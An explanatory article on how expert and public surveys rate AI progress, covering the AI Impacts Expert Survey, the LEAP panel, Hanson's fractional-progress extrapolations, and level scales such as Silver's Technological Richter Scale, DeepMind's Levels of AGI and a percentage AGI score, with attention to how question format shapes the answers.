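# How experts and the public rate the current stage of AI progress, and how question format shapes the answers

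## What does it mean to rate the stage of AI progress?

Surveys about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) ask people to judge how far the technology has come, how far it has to go and how fast it is moving. Expert surveys go back to at least 2009. Respondents may be AI researchers, forecasters with good track records or members of the public, and they answer in percentages, years, probabilities or levels on a scale. There is no agreed measure of the stage AI has reached, so each answer is a judgement, and readers need the exact question to make sense of it.

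Two projects supply much of the evidence. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which it sends to people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same experts, forecasters and members of the US public answer new questions roughly once a month. Both projects' questions on AI progress, like those in opinion polls, mostly fall into four kinds: position, threshold, timing and pace.

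A position question is about how far along AI is. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the October 2025 paper on two rounds of the Expert Survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers to picture their own research area at three points: where it stood when they started working in it (A), where it stands now (B), and where it would have to be "to attain human level abilities" (C). They then asked what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had come so far.

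A threshold question has a yes-or-no answer. The plainest example is "Is AGI here?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though people dispute what the term covers. In LEAP's closest question, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A panelist who thought AGI had already arrived could therefore still answer well below 100% if they expected other panelists to keep disagreeing.

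Respondents to a timing question estimate when something will happen. The Expert Survey's main example concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In one version, respondents estimate in how many years there will be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of this.

Pace questions are about the speed of progress, and often whether that speed is right. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what speed of worldwide AI development over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future", with options from "much slower" to "much faster". Because this question is about values, no later event can prove an answer wrong. They also asked a factual pace question, whether progress in the respondent's area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it.

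Converting one kind of answer into another requires further assumptions. For example, a researcher can believe, without contradiction, that a field has covered 90% of the distance, that the last tenth will take fifty years, and that progress should speed up.

### A zero, an end point and a unit

A position rating is the distance from a starting point to the present divided by the distance from that starting point to an end point. To compute it, a respondent needs both points and a unit of distance. Most questions specify one or two of these at best, and respondents fill in the rest themselves.

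The Expert Survey sets zero at the start of each respondent's own career, so the starting point differs from person to person by design. Two researchers who agree completely about the present can therefore give different answers. Suppose both place their field at 80 on a shared scale where human level is 100. The older researcher started when the field stood at 20, and answers that it has covered 60 of the 80 points to human level, or 75%. The younger one started when it stood at 60, and answers 20 out of 40, or 50%.

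The end point can change just as easily, because "human level" might mean a typical adult, a good professional or the best person in the world. If the older researcher means the best person in the world and places that level at 140, the 75% drops to 50%. Careful surveyors have this problem too. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 post defines AGI by comparison with a professional at the 90th percentile in its main text, but uses "top human performance" in a footnote.

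The unit is the least visible of the three and can matter most. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the best time horizon at 80% success as 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, after METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the zero is a one-minute task and the end point is an eight-hour one, someone who counts in minutes would say that AI had covered 19% of the distance in April and 39% in May. Someone who counts in doublings would say 73% and then 85%. They would draw different conclusions from the same two test results about how much happened in those weeks and how much is left.

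### The two surveys

AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the journal JMLR, and wrote to every author whose address it could find. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

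AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods compares the survey's 15% response rate with an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A low rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To limit this bias, AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague, describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. It also looked up demographic details of people who had not replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others did, so a representative sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates. These checks cover only traits that researchers can look up, so they don't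 directly measure what the 85% who did not reply think about AI.

Random assignment is the most useful part of the design for measuring how much wording matters. In a split-sample experiment, researchers randomly assign different versions of a question to different parts of a sample, so any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the question rather than the people. Grace and colleagues did this with all their questions about when a milestone would arrive. Half the respondents were given probabilities and supplied the years (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half were given years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities (the fixed-years format). Each person kept the same format throughout.

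Random assignment also kept the survey short, since most respondents saw only some of the questions. Each result is therefore based on fewer than the full 2,778 respondents: 1,714 for the forecast of high-level machine intelligence, 774 for full automation of labour (machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people), and about 250 for each single task. For the timing questions, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The survey's headline years are those in which the average curve reached 50%, not the medians of the years that people named.

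LEAP is smaller on the expert side and asks more of its members. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count everyone who completed at least one of the first three surveys:

| Group | Members | Main route of recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Most-cited authors; authors of top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models; employees of heavily funded AI companies |
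| Economists | 68 | Most-cited authors on AI and technology; a standing US panel of economists; attendees of economics conferences on AI |
| AI policy staff | 119 | Research staff at institutions active in AI policy |
| Superforecasters | 60 | The list kept by the company Good Judgment Inc. |
| US public | about 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants in the institute's earlier studies |

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, most of them from the top 2% of a US government-funded forecasting tournament. The 339 experts also include people whom other invitees recommended and 12 honorees from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. The two projects therefore define "expert" differently. A doctoral student with one accepted conference paper qualifies for the Expert Survey, while the Forecasting Research Institute sought people whom a policymaker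 would be likely to consult.

Only about 7% of those people took part, or 280 of the 4,013 names on the lists, not counting recommended members. The participants were not typical of those invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the invitees but only 8% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily than others' so that the sample matches the make-up of the group it represents. The correction hardly changed the results, which is reassuring about the traits they weighted on, but two people with the same age, job and affiliations can still differ in how willing they are to spend time on AI forecasts.

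The same worry applies more strongly to LEAP's public sample. It comes from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys, whereas Pew Research Center (2015) set out to build its own panel from randomly selected adults. Murphy and colleagues weight the public answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party, but these weights cannot correct for the fact that the respondents had already stayed in forecasting studies lasting several weeks.

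Each LEAP survey has five or six forecasting questions. The first went out in June 2025, and the tenth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. Not every member answers every time: the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Because the same people return, analysts can see individuals change their minds. The Expert Survey draws a new pool of authors for each round, so a shift between rounds may reflect new opinions or new people. (Grace and colleagues checked one such change, the extra venues in 2023, and found that authors from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else.)

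The institute writes LEAP questions whose answers it can check later, so nearly all of them are forecasting questions. The Expert Survey's fraction question is unusual because it asks directly about the present.

### How people arrive at an answer

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps, and problems can arise at each one when the question is about AI. The steps are understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement, and fitting that judgement to the available answers.

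AI Impacts tests for misunderstanding by having trial respondents talk aloud as they work through the survey, but some misunderstandings remain. In 2023 Grace and colleagues threw out 555 answers, about 3% of the milestone answers they collected, because the probabilities fell over time. Those answers implied that a machine was more likely to have reached a milestone within ten years than within twenty, which is impossible. Other respondents gave three probabilities that added up to 100, apparently treating them as shares of a total. The respondents who made these errors were published AI researchers. Checking the numbers exposes errors like these, but it can't reveal whether a respondent read "human level" in an unintended way. Murphy and colleagues dropped an entire question on the use of AI in school lessons because so many panelists had misread it.

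Recall is a problem because most people have no ready answer. Only 7.6% of the Expert Survey's respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The rest had to form an answer on the spot from whatever came to mind, perhaps a recent headline or a system they had tried months earlier, and such memories go out of date quickly in this field. LEAP's organisers try to help by printing background information and past figures beside each question.

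That help can also bias the judgement through anchoring, the pull that a number or option shown in a question exerts on the answer. When LEAP panelists forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, they saw a starting figure of 2%. The economists behind that figure later revised their estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18%. It might have been higher if the panelists had seen 4.1%, but we can't tell because they all saw the same figure.

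Judgements can also reflect what people hope or fear instead of what they expect. Murphy and colleagues list this among the persistent weaknesses of AI surveys, and they offer prizes for accuracy to counter it. Prizes work best when the outcome will be known soon, so they can do little for a question about 2100.

Respondents then have to fit their judgement to the answer format. Some people in the Expert Survey typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, and the analysts converted it. Others wrote "never", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. On the question about the preferred rate of progress, the analysts excluded the 29 people who chose "other". A researcher who wanted AI development to stop altogether, or to slow down in some fields and speed up in others, had to choose either "other" or an option that did not match their view.

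## What share of the distance to human-level AI do researchers say has been covered?

The practice of asking researchers how much of the way to human ability their field has come began with *AI Progress Estimate*, an August 2012 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. He asked how far AI had come in the previous twenty years compared with how far it still had to go. Hanson had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and had just presented a paper at UAI, a conference on probabilistic methods in AI. He guessed that, in the areas he knew best, the field had covered 5–10% of the distance in those twenty years without noticeably speeding up.

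A few other people at UAI with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Until 2017 Hanson kept putting the question to experts he met at conferences, workshops and private events, and he added their replies to the post:

| Subfield | Expert and year | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic methods | Several UAI attendees, 2012 | 5–10% | None |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None |
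| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Not given |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not given |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | Not given |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower |
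| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower |
| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | Not given |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| Constraint satisfaction | Henry Kautz, 2016 | Already past human level | Not given |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
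| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given |

Nine of the fifteen answers are between 5% and 10%, and three are below 1%. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that obey a set of rules, as in drawing up a timetable. Faltings thought machines had passed people at this twenty years earlier, and Kautz thought they had been level with people then and had become better since.

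Peter Norvig, a well-known AI researcher at Google, gave no percentage. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, and that deeper question answering still had far to go. "From unusable to usable" is a clear judgement of progress, but it doesn't correspond to any particular percentage. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, which tabulates the replies, leaves his row blank, with a note that the answer is hard to fit into the framework.

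Of the nine experts who mentioned the pace of progress, three reported no change, four a speed-up and two a slowdown. The reports of no change all date from 2012, and the reports of a speed-up date from 2014 or later. Three of the four experts who reported a speed-up placed it in the previous two to five years. This would fit a change that began around 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests. But nine replies are too few to establish that, and Hanson asked experts he happened to meet, with only one person for most subfields.

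### Turning a share into a date

Hanson wanted the shares in order to make a forecast. He called the method an "outside view" calculation, meaning one that relies on how fast things have gone so far and needs no theory of what remains to be done. Suppose a field has covered a share *f* of the distance in *t* years. At the same average speed the whole distance takes *t*/*f* years. Since *t* of those years have already passed, the time remaining is

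*t*/*f* − *t* = *t*(1 − *f*)/*f*

If a field has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, covering the rest at the same rate would take 20 × 0.95/0.05 = 380 years. If it has covered 10%, the rest would take 20 × 0.90/0.10 = 180 years. An expert could easily be unsure whether the share is 5% or 10%, and the two answers give estimates 200 years apart. At 1%, the estimate is 1,980 years. Hanson concluded that AI probably had at least a century to go at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries.

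The qualification "at current rates" matters a great deal. Suppose the field that covered 10% in twenty years made three quarters of that progress in the second decade. It then covered 2.5 points in the first decade and 7.5 in the second, and has 90 left. At the average pace of both decades, the rest takes 180 years. At the second decade's pace of 0.75 points a year, it takes 120. But if the pace keeps tripling each decade, as it did from the first to the second, the field covers 22.5 points in the third decade and 67.5 in the fourth, so the remaining 90 points take 20 years.

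The same set of answers is therefore compatible with 180, 120 or 20 more years. Knowing that progress was faster in the second decade isn't enough to choose between these figures. Even if we knew how much faster, we wouldn't know whether the acceleration will continue. If it stops, using the second decade's pace instead of the average over both decades can at most halve the remaining time, because that pace is twice the average even if all the progress came in the second decade. In that extreme case, a 5% answer would still imply 190 years.

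Assuming a constant pace of progress can be badly misleading, as natural language processing shows. At a constant pace, Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% implies another 80 years, which would put human-level language abilities in about 2093. But by the end of 2022, chatbots available to anyone online could write a passable school essay.

Hanson does not seem to have taken the longest extrapolations literally either. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he was asked for the year in which AGI would be as likely as not, and he answered that it "probably won't be here until 2150". That is later than most forecasters expect, but more than two centuries earlier than the median of his survey implies.

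### The same question in the 2016 Expert Survey

AI Impacts used Hanson's method in the first round of its Expert Survey. According to *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the organisers wanted to estimate the date of human-level AI in several ways, so that the result would not depend on the quirks of one wording. The indirect way was to extrapolate from fractional progress.

Respondents rated progress in the research area they had worked in longest, using the points A (when they started), B (now) and C (human level), and said how many years they had worked in it. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* defines C as the point where software has "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". A speech-recognition researcher could therefore answer 90% for speech recognition while thinking that AI as a whole had barely started.

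The survey received 111 answers to the question. AI Impacts used 107 of them, leaving out those that put the area at 100% or more. It applied the formula to each person's answer and took the median. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (the last word stands for human-level AI) compares the results with Hanson's, counting all the dates from 2020:

| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 | Implied year |
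|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| Rated machine learning as a whole | 69 (disputed below) | 32 | 2052 |
| Rated a narrow subfield | 70 (disputed below) | 44 | 2064 |

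AI Impacts published these results as dates, but the same formula can convert them back into shares. If a researcher has spent *t* years in a field and *r* years remain, the share covered is *f* = *t*/(*t* + *r*). The overall median was 36 years from 2020, or 40 years from 2016, when people answered. With 40 years remaining, the share is 11% for a researcher five years into a field and 33% for one twenty years in. These figures roughly indicate the answers people gave, but neither is the survey's median share, because respondents had careers of many lengths.

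### Why the two surveys differ tenfold

Accelerating progress is the most obvious possible explanation for why newer researchers' answers imply earlier dates. In 2016, 67% of respondents said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their time there, and only 10% said that the first half had been faster. If progress is accelerating, recent arrivals have seen only the faster period, so their answers will imply earlier dates even if everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose that on a scale where human level is 100, a field stood at 10 in 1996, 15 in 2006 and 30 in 2016. A researcher who started in 1996 has seen it gain 20 points in twenty years, and at that pace the remaining 70 points would take 70 years. A researcher who started in 2006 has seen it gain 15 points in ten years, and at that pace the remaining 70 would take about 47 years.

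The gap in the survey is much wider than that. Counted from 2016, the median time remaining is 146 years for people with at least twenty years in the field and 28 years for people with under ten. These medians correspond to an answer of 12% for a veteran with exactly twenty years' experience and 15% for a newcomer with five. The two shares are nearly the same, although the veteran is describing twenty years of progress and the newcomer five.

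If the two researchers agree on how far the field still has to go, their answers can both be right only if it went backwards between 1996 and 2011. On a scale where the field's position in 2011, when the newcomer arrived, is zero and human level is 100, the newcomer's answer means that the field has gained 15 points in five years and has 85 to go. If the veteran also sees 85 points remaining, an answer of 12% means that the field has gained fewer than 12 points in twenty years, which is less than the newcomer's figure for the last five.

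Acceleration therefore can't explain the whole difference between the typical veteran and the typical newcomer. The veterans may have worked in slower areas, or had a more demanding idea of human level. Or people may name a similar, fairly small percentage however long their careers have been, in which case the formula would give a distant date for veterans and a near one for newcomers. Chance may also play a large part, since only eight people in the survey had at least twenty years' experience.

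Later evidence suggests that veterans do not expect human-level AI to take much longer than newer researchers do. Grace and colleagues divided 208 respondents to the 2023 survey into four groups by time in the field and found no significant difference in their direct forecasts for high-level machine intelligence. The comparison is imperfect, because it comes from a later year and a sample that small could hide a moderate effect. But a fivefold gap like the one in the extrapolated dates would probably have shown up, so much of that gap probably comes from the extrapolation method.

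### The case for asking only veterans

Hanson attributed the tenfold difference to his having asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. In February 2020 he suggested that AI Impacts limit its sample in the same way, and doing so raised the 2016 median from 36 years to 142. Hanson's figure is 2.6 times this new median.

People who have spent twenty years in a field are worth asking because they have seen both fast and slow progress. Hanson argues, according to a summary of his views published by AI Impacts, that the current AI boom does not look different from earlier ones and that nobody has a good sense of how much research human-level AI still requires. On this view, a newcomer who extrapolates from five good years is making the same mistake as people in earlier booms.

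Hanson also worried about which fields people choose to rate, because in hindsight anyone can define an area that has made great progress. He therefore asked experts to judge each field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier. The 2016 survey had no such safeguard, so a respondent who answered "deep learning" was rating an area that had attracted so many researchers because it was doing well.

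The main objection is that a long average works only if the future resembles the whole period. If progress has permanently sped up, the slow early years make the average too low, and the most experienced people give the most misleading extrapolations. The computing power available to AI researchers also grew enormously over the twenty years in question, so projecting "the same rate of progress" for another 380 years requires an assumption about centuries of further growth in computing. Judging fields by their old definitions also leaves out any new field that turns out to matter.

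In 2020, AI Impacts left open whether the recent speed-up would continue, which would make the veterans' dates too late, or was not typical of what was coming, which would make their dates better. Answers since then suggest that it continued. In 2022, 56% of the Expert Survey's respondents reported faster progress in the second half of their time in their area, and 60% did in 2023, by which time a boom like the earlier ones should have started to fade.

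### Subfields and missing answers

Hanson's experts worked in several areas that nobody in the 2016 survey named, such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. The 2016 respondents had published at conferences on machine learning, the part of AI that was advancing fastest. This difference in fields must explain some of the difference between the surveys' results, but the published figures don't show how much, because no one asked both groups about the same list of fields.

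In the 2016 survey, answers from people who rated machine learning or deep learning as a whole imply that human-level performance was 32 years away. Answers from people who rated something narrower, such as robotics or natural language processing, imply 44 years. The first figure should be at least as large as the second if machine learning as a whole reaches human level only when all its parts do. Perhaps people who rate the whole field think of its best-known successes, while specialists think of the problems they have failed to solve.

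I would not lean on that 12-year difference, however, and neither should the reader.

AI Impacts counts 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, a total of 139, but it used only 107 answers. At least one of the two counts is wrong, and the medians may be affected too.

Leaving out answers of 100% or more biases the result towards later dates, because it removes the fields that respondents say have already reached human level. The effect is small. If the four missing answers in the 2016 survey were included as the shortest times, the median would move only two places towards the shorter end of a list of more than a hundred.

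The same check works for Hanson's survey, where the individual answers are public. If the two constraint-satisfaction answers are counted as the shortest times, the median of the fifteen is Mitchell's 2012 answer of 5%. It implies 380 more years from 2012, or 372 from 2020, which is AI Impacts' figure. Without those two answers, the median is 374 years.

### How far to trust the implied dates

The 36 years that AI Impacts derived from the 2016 shares match the same survey's direct forecast. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 40 years of 2016, which is 36 years from 2020. The exact match is partly luck, because there are so many figures to compare. The survey's other ways of asking for a date gave quite different answers, and the extrapolated times range from 24 to 142 years depending on experience.

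The two questions also have different end points. To link them, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median research area reaches human level. This assumption could place the arrival too early, because general ability may depend on the slowest areas or on ones that don't exist yet. It could also place the arrival too late. Grace and colleagues point out that some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and others are outcomes, such as speech recognition. If one method succeeds at everything, human-level AI can arrive while most other methods are still far from human level.

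### The question since 2016

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the question with the same wording as in 2016, and the organisers asked it again in October 2023. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report a median projection of 19 years, or 2042, while the 2016 answers had implied 2056. When asked directly, the 2023 respondents put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 24 years away, so the two methods again gave similar results.

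The 19 years may even be too long. The paper describes the calculation as time divided by the fraction of progress, so the result includes the years the respondent has already worked. A researcher who has covered 25% of the distance in five years gets 20 years from that formula but has only 15 left. AI Impacts subtracted the years already worked when it analysed the 2016 answers. If it did not do so in 2023, the typical time remaining was several years less than 19, because the median respondent had worked in their area for five years.

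For that median career of five years, a projection of 19 years corresponds to an answer of 21% if the 19 years are the time remaining, and 26% if they cover the whole distance. The same calculation gave 11% for 2016. Researchers with similar experience thus seem to have given roughly twice the 2016 figure for the share their field had covered since they joined it, although different people answered in the two years and many of them worked in different areas.

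No results for this question seem to have been published from the 2024 round, so the latest published answers are more than three years old. Most of the researchers who gave them had started in their field only a few years before ChatGPT came out.

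## How do level scales and scores put a number on AI progress?

In a fractional-progress question, each researcher picks their own starting point, end point and unit. Level scales and scoring schemes fix some of these in advance, which makes it easier to compare different people's answers or different AI systems' results. Three come up often in discussions of AI. The Technological Richter Scale ranks technologies by how much they change society. Levels of AGI, a scheme from Google DeepMind, rates a system by how well it performs compared with people and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. The AGI score, a percentage published in October 2025, adds up a system's marks on ten mental abilities.

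A high score on one scale doesn't guarantee a high score on another. A very intelligent model would have little effect on society if nobody used it, and the iPhone changed daily life without being intelligent.

### Ranking AI by its effect on society

The statistician and writer Nate Silver introduced the Technological Richter Scale in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. As on the earthquake scale, each level is ten times as powerful as the one below it and about ten times as rare. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* quotes Silver's definitions of all ten levels. Level 1 is like a half-formed thought in the shower. At level 4 somebody pays for the invention, and at level 5 it matters within its own category, as Cool Ranch Doritos do among snacks. Level 6 ranges from Post-it notes at the bottom to the video recorder near the top.

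People disagree about where particular inventions belong. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, at level 7 and the microwave oven at level 6. Mowshowitz ran a poll comparing the blockchain with several level 6 inventions, and the blockchain lost heavily. In another poll, electricity easily beat cars and the internet, although Silver puts all three at level 8.

Silver also puts nuclear weapons at level 9, partly because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. The scale therefore counts some effects that have not happened, which makes it harder to say where AI stands now. Mowshowitz thought AI had not yet had as much impact as the level 7 technologies, but that the models of the time would take it to level 8 once people learned to use them fully. Someone who holds both views could rate AI below 7 if asked about its effects so far, or at 8 if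 asked about its effects to come.

A higher level isn't necessarily better news, either. Silver's level 10 includes AI taking control of the planet from humans.

### What LEAP's panelists expect by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panelists in summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, how likely AI's impact in 2040 was to reach each level of the scale. The answers are forecasts, so a panelist could place today's AI at level 6 and still expect level 9 by 2040.

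The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average probabilities from spring 2026. The last row is 100% minus the sum of the other rows.

| Level | Label and examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Technology of the epoch: the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium: agriculture, the printing press | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | Technology of the century: electricity, cars, the internet | 35% | 34% |
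| 7 or lower | Technology of the decade (credit cards, social media) or less | 30% | 34.5% |

Experts gave a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, up from 63% in summer 2025. The public gave 43% that summer. The experts' probability for level 9 or above rose less, from 32% to 35%.

Among people who took part both times, the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The superforecasters' mean rose about twice as much as the experts', to slightly above the experts' initial mean.

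Although the means shifted little over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by as much, while 74% stayed within one level. The level each person rated most likely changed more noticeably. Among experts who answered twice, the share choosing level 8 grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 in 2025 (38% of them) to level 8 in 2026 (43%).

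Mowshowitz would probably question the 24% that the experts give level 9, which is more than twice what they give level 10. He finds it hard to imagine AI becoming as important as agriculture or fire without reaching level 10 soon afterwards, because AI that capable could help build something smarter. The two views could be compatible if AI reaches level 9 only shortly before the 2040 deadline. Otherwise, the experts must think that AI could transform society and then stay at level 9 for years.

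### The trouble with averaging levels

The experts' mean was 8.06, but they put only 35% of their probability on level 8 (a technology of the century) and spread the rest on both sides. The mean alone doesn't show this spread. A panel split evenly between level 6 (something like the video recorder) and level 10 (a new epoch) would have a mean of 8, the same as a panel in which everyone chose level 8.

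Taking a mean also assumes that all the steps are the same size. The levels are ordered categories, so we know that 9 is above 8 and 8 is above 7, but not how the gaps compare. If each step multiplies the impact by ten, as in Silver's earthquake analogy, the steps are equal as ratios. But the factor of ten is an assumption, because nobody has measured the impact of credit cards and electricity in a common unit. Even for earthquakes, the factor depends on what you measure, since each step means ten times the ground motion but about 32 times the energy. The labels "year", "decade", "century" and "millennium" go up by tens, but they describe how rarely such technologies arrive, not how large their impact is.

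Suppose the factor of ten is right. The mean level still differs from the level of the mean impact. If a level 8 technology has an impact of 1, then level 9 has 10, level 10 has 100 and level 7 has 0.1. Counting everything below level 8 as level 7, the experts' average probabilities give an expected impact of

0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 + 0.30 × 0.1 ≈ 13.8

An expected impact of 13.8 corresponds to level 9.1 on the scale, a full level above the experts' mean of 8.06. About 80% of that impact comes from the 11% chance of level 10. Moving two percentage points of probability from level 8 to level 10 would raise the mean level by only 0.04 but the expected impact by 14%.

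The mean level describes a middling expectation, while the mean impact suits someone who cares most about extreme outcomes. The chance of reaching at least level 8 avoids the choice between these averages, because it depends only on the order of the levels, not on the distances between them. The mean does reflect small changes that the median can miss. For example, the median level of the experts' average forecast was 8 in both rounds, even though the forecast shifted slightly.

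### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI in 2023. The scale rates a system by what it can do, regardless of how. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify AI agents, the scale doesn't require physical abilities but treats a system that has them as more general.

The scheme has six levels of performance, starting with no AI (level 0) and "Emerging" (level 1). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the upper four in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*: a "Competent" system (level 2) performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system (level 3) at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system (level 4) at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system (level 5) outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version, for systems that do one kind of task, and a general version, for systems that reach the threshold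 across most tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI, while the AI systems of around 2024 counted only as Emerging AGI.

Distinguishing breadth from performance helps explain why informed people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when AI systems began to have language. That view is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about breadth, but someone who also requires expert performance could conclude from the same early models that AGI was a long way off.

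Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats breadth as all or nothing. They propose five degrees, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between narrow and general, for systems that handle complex tasks in several domains. Finer categories would show progress that the original scheme misses, but they require more decisions about which tasks count and how many are enough.

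Like Silver's levels, these are ordered steps of unequal size. Competent and Expert are 40 percentile points apart, while Expert and Virtuoso are only 9 apart. If skill follows a bell curve, the two steps are closer in size, at about 1.3 and 1.0 standard deviations (a measure of spread). The size of the last step, to level 5, depends on how many people are in the comparison group. In a group of a million skilled adults, the best would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the Virtuoso threshold, so reaching level 5 could take more improvement than the previous two steps combined.

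A general rating also depends on meeting a minimum standard across tasks, so a system can improve at its best tasks without its rating changing. A system that beats 99% of skilled adults at 40% of tasks and fails the rest is still rated Emerging. That rating would be a poor guide to the system's usefulness, but it would help keep people from assuming that the system can do everything.

To place a current system on the scheme, evaluators need to know how skilled adults do on the same tasks, and they rarely have that information. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, says that existing tests leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. For example, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 72.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. That figure is the share of marks the model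 earned, so it doesn't show whether the model beats half of skilled computer users or nearly all of them.

One result on the list does include a human comparison. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person in the comparison group on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. That would rate as at least Competent on this kind of task if the group consisted of skilled adults. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

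### An AGI score in per cent

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set out to turn "how far are we from AGI?" into a sum that anyone can check. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. For the list of abilities they turned to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built up from a century of statistical work on ability tests. They give each of ten abilities 10 points and published scores for two OpenAI models:

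| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
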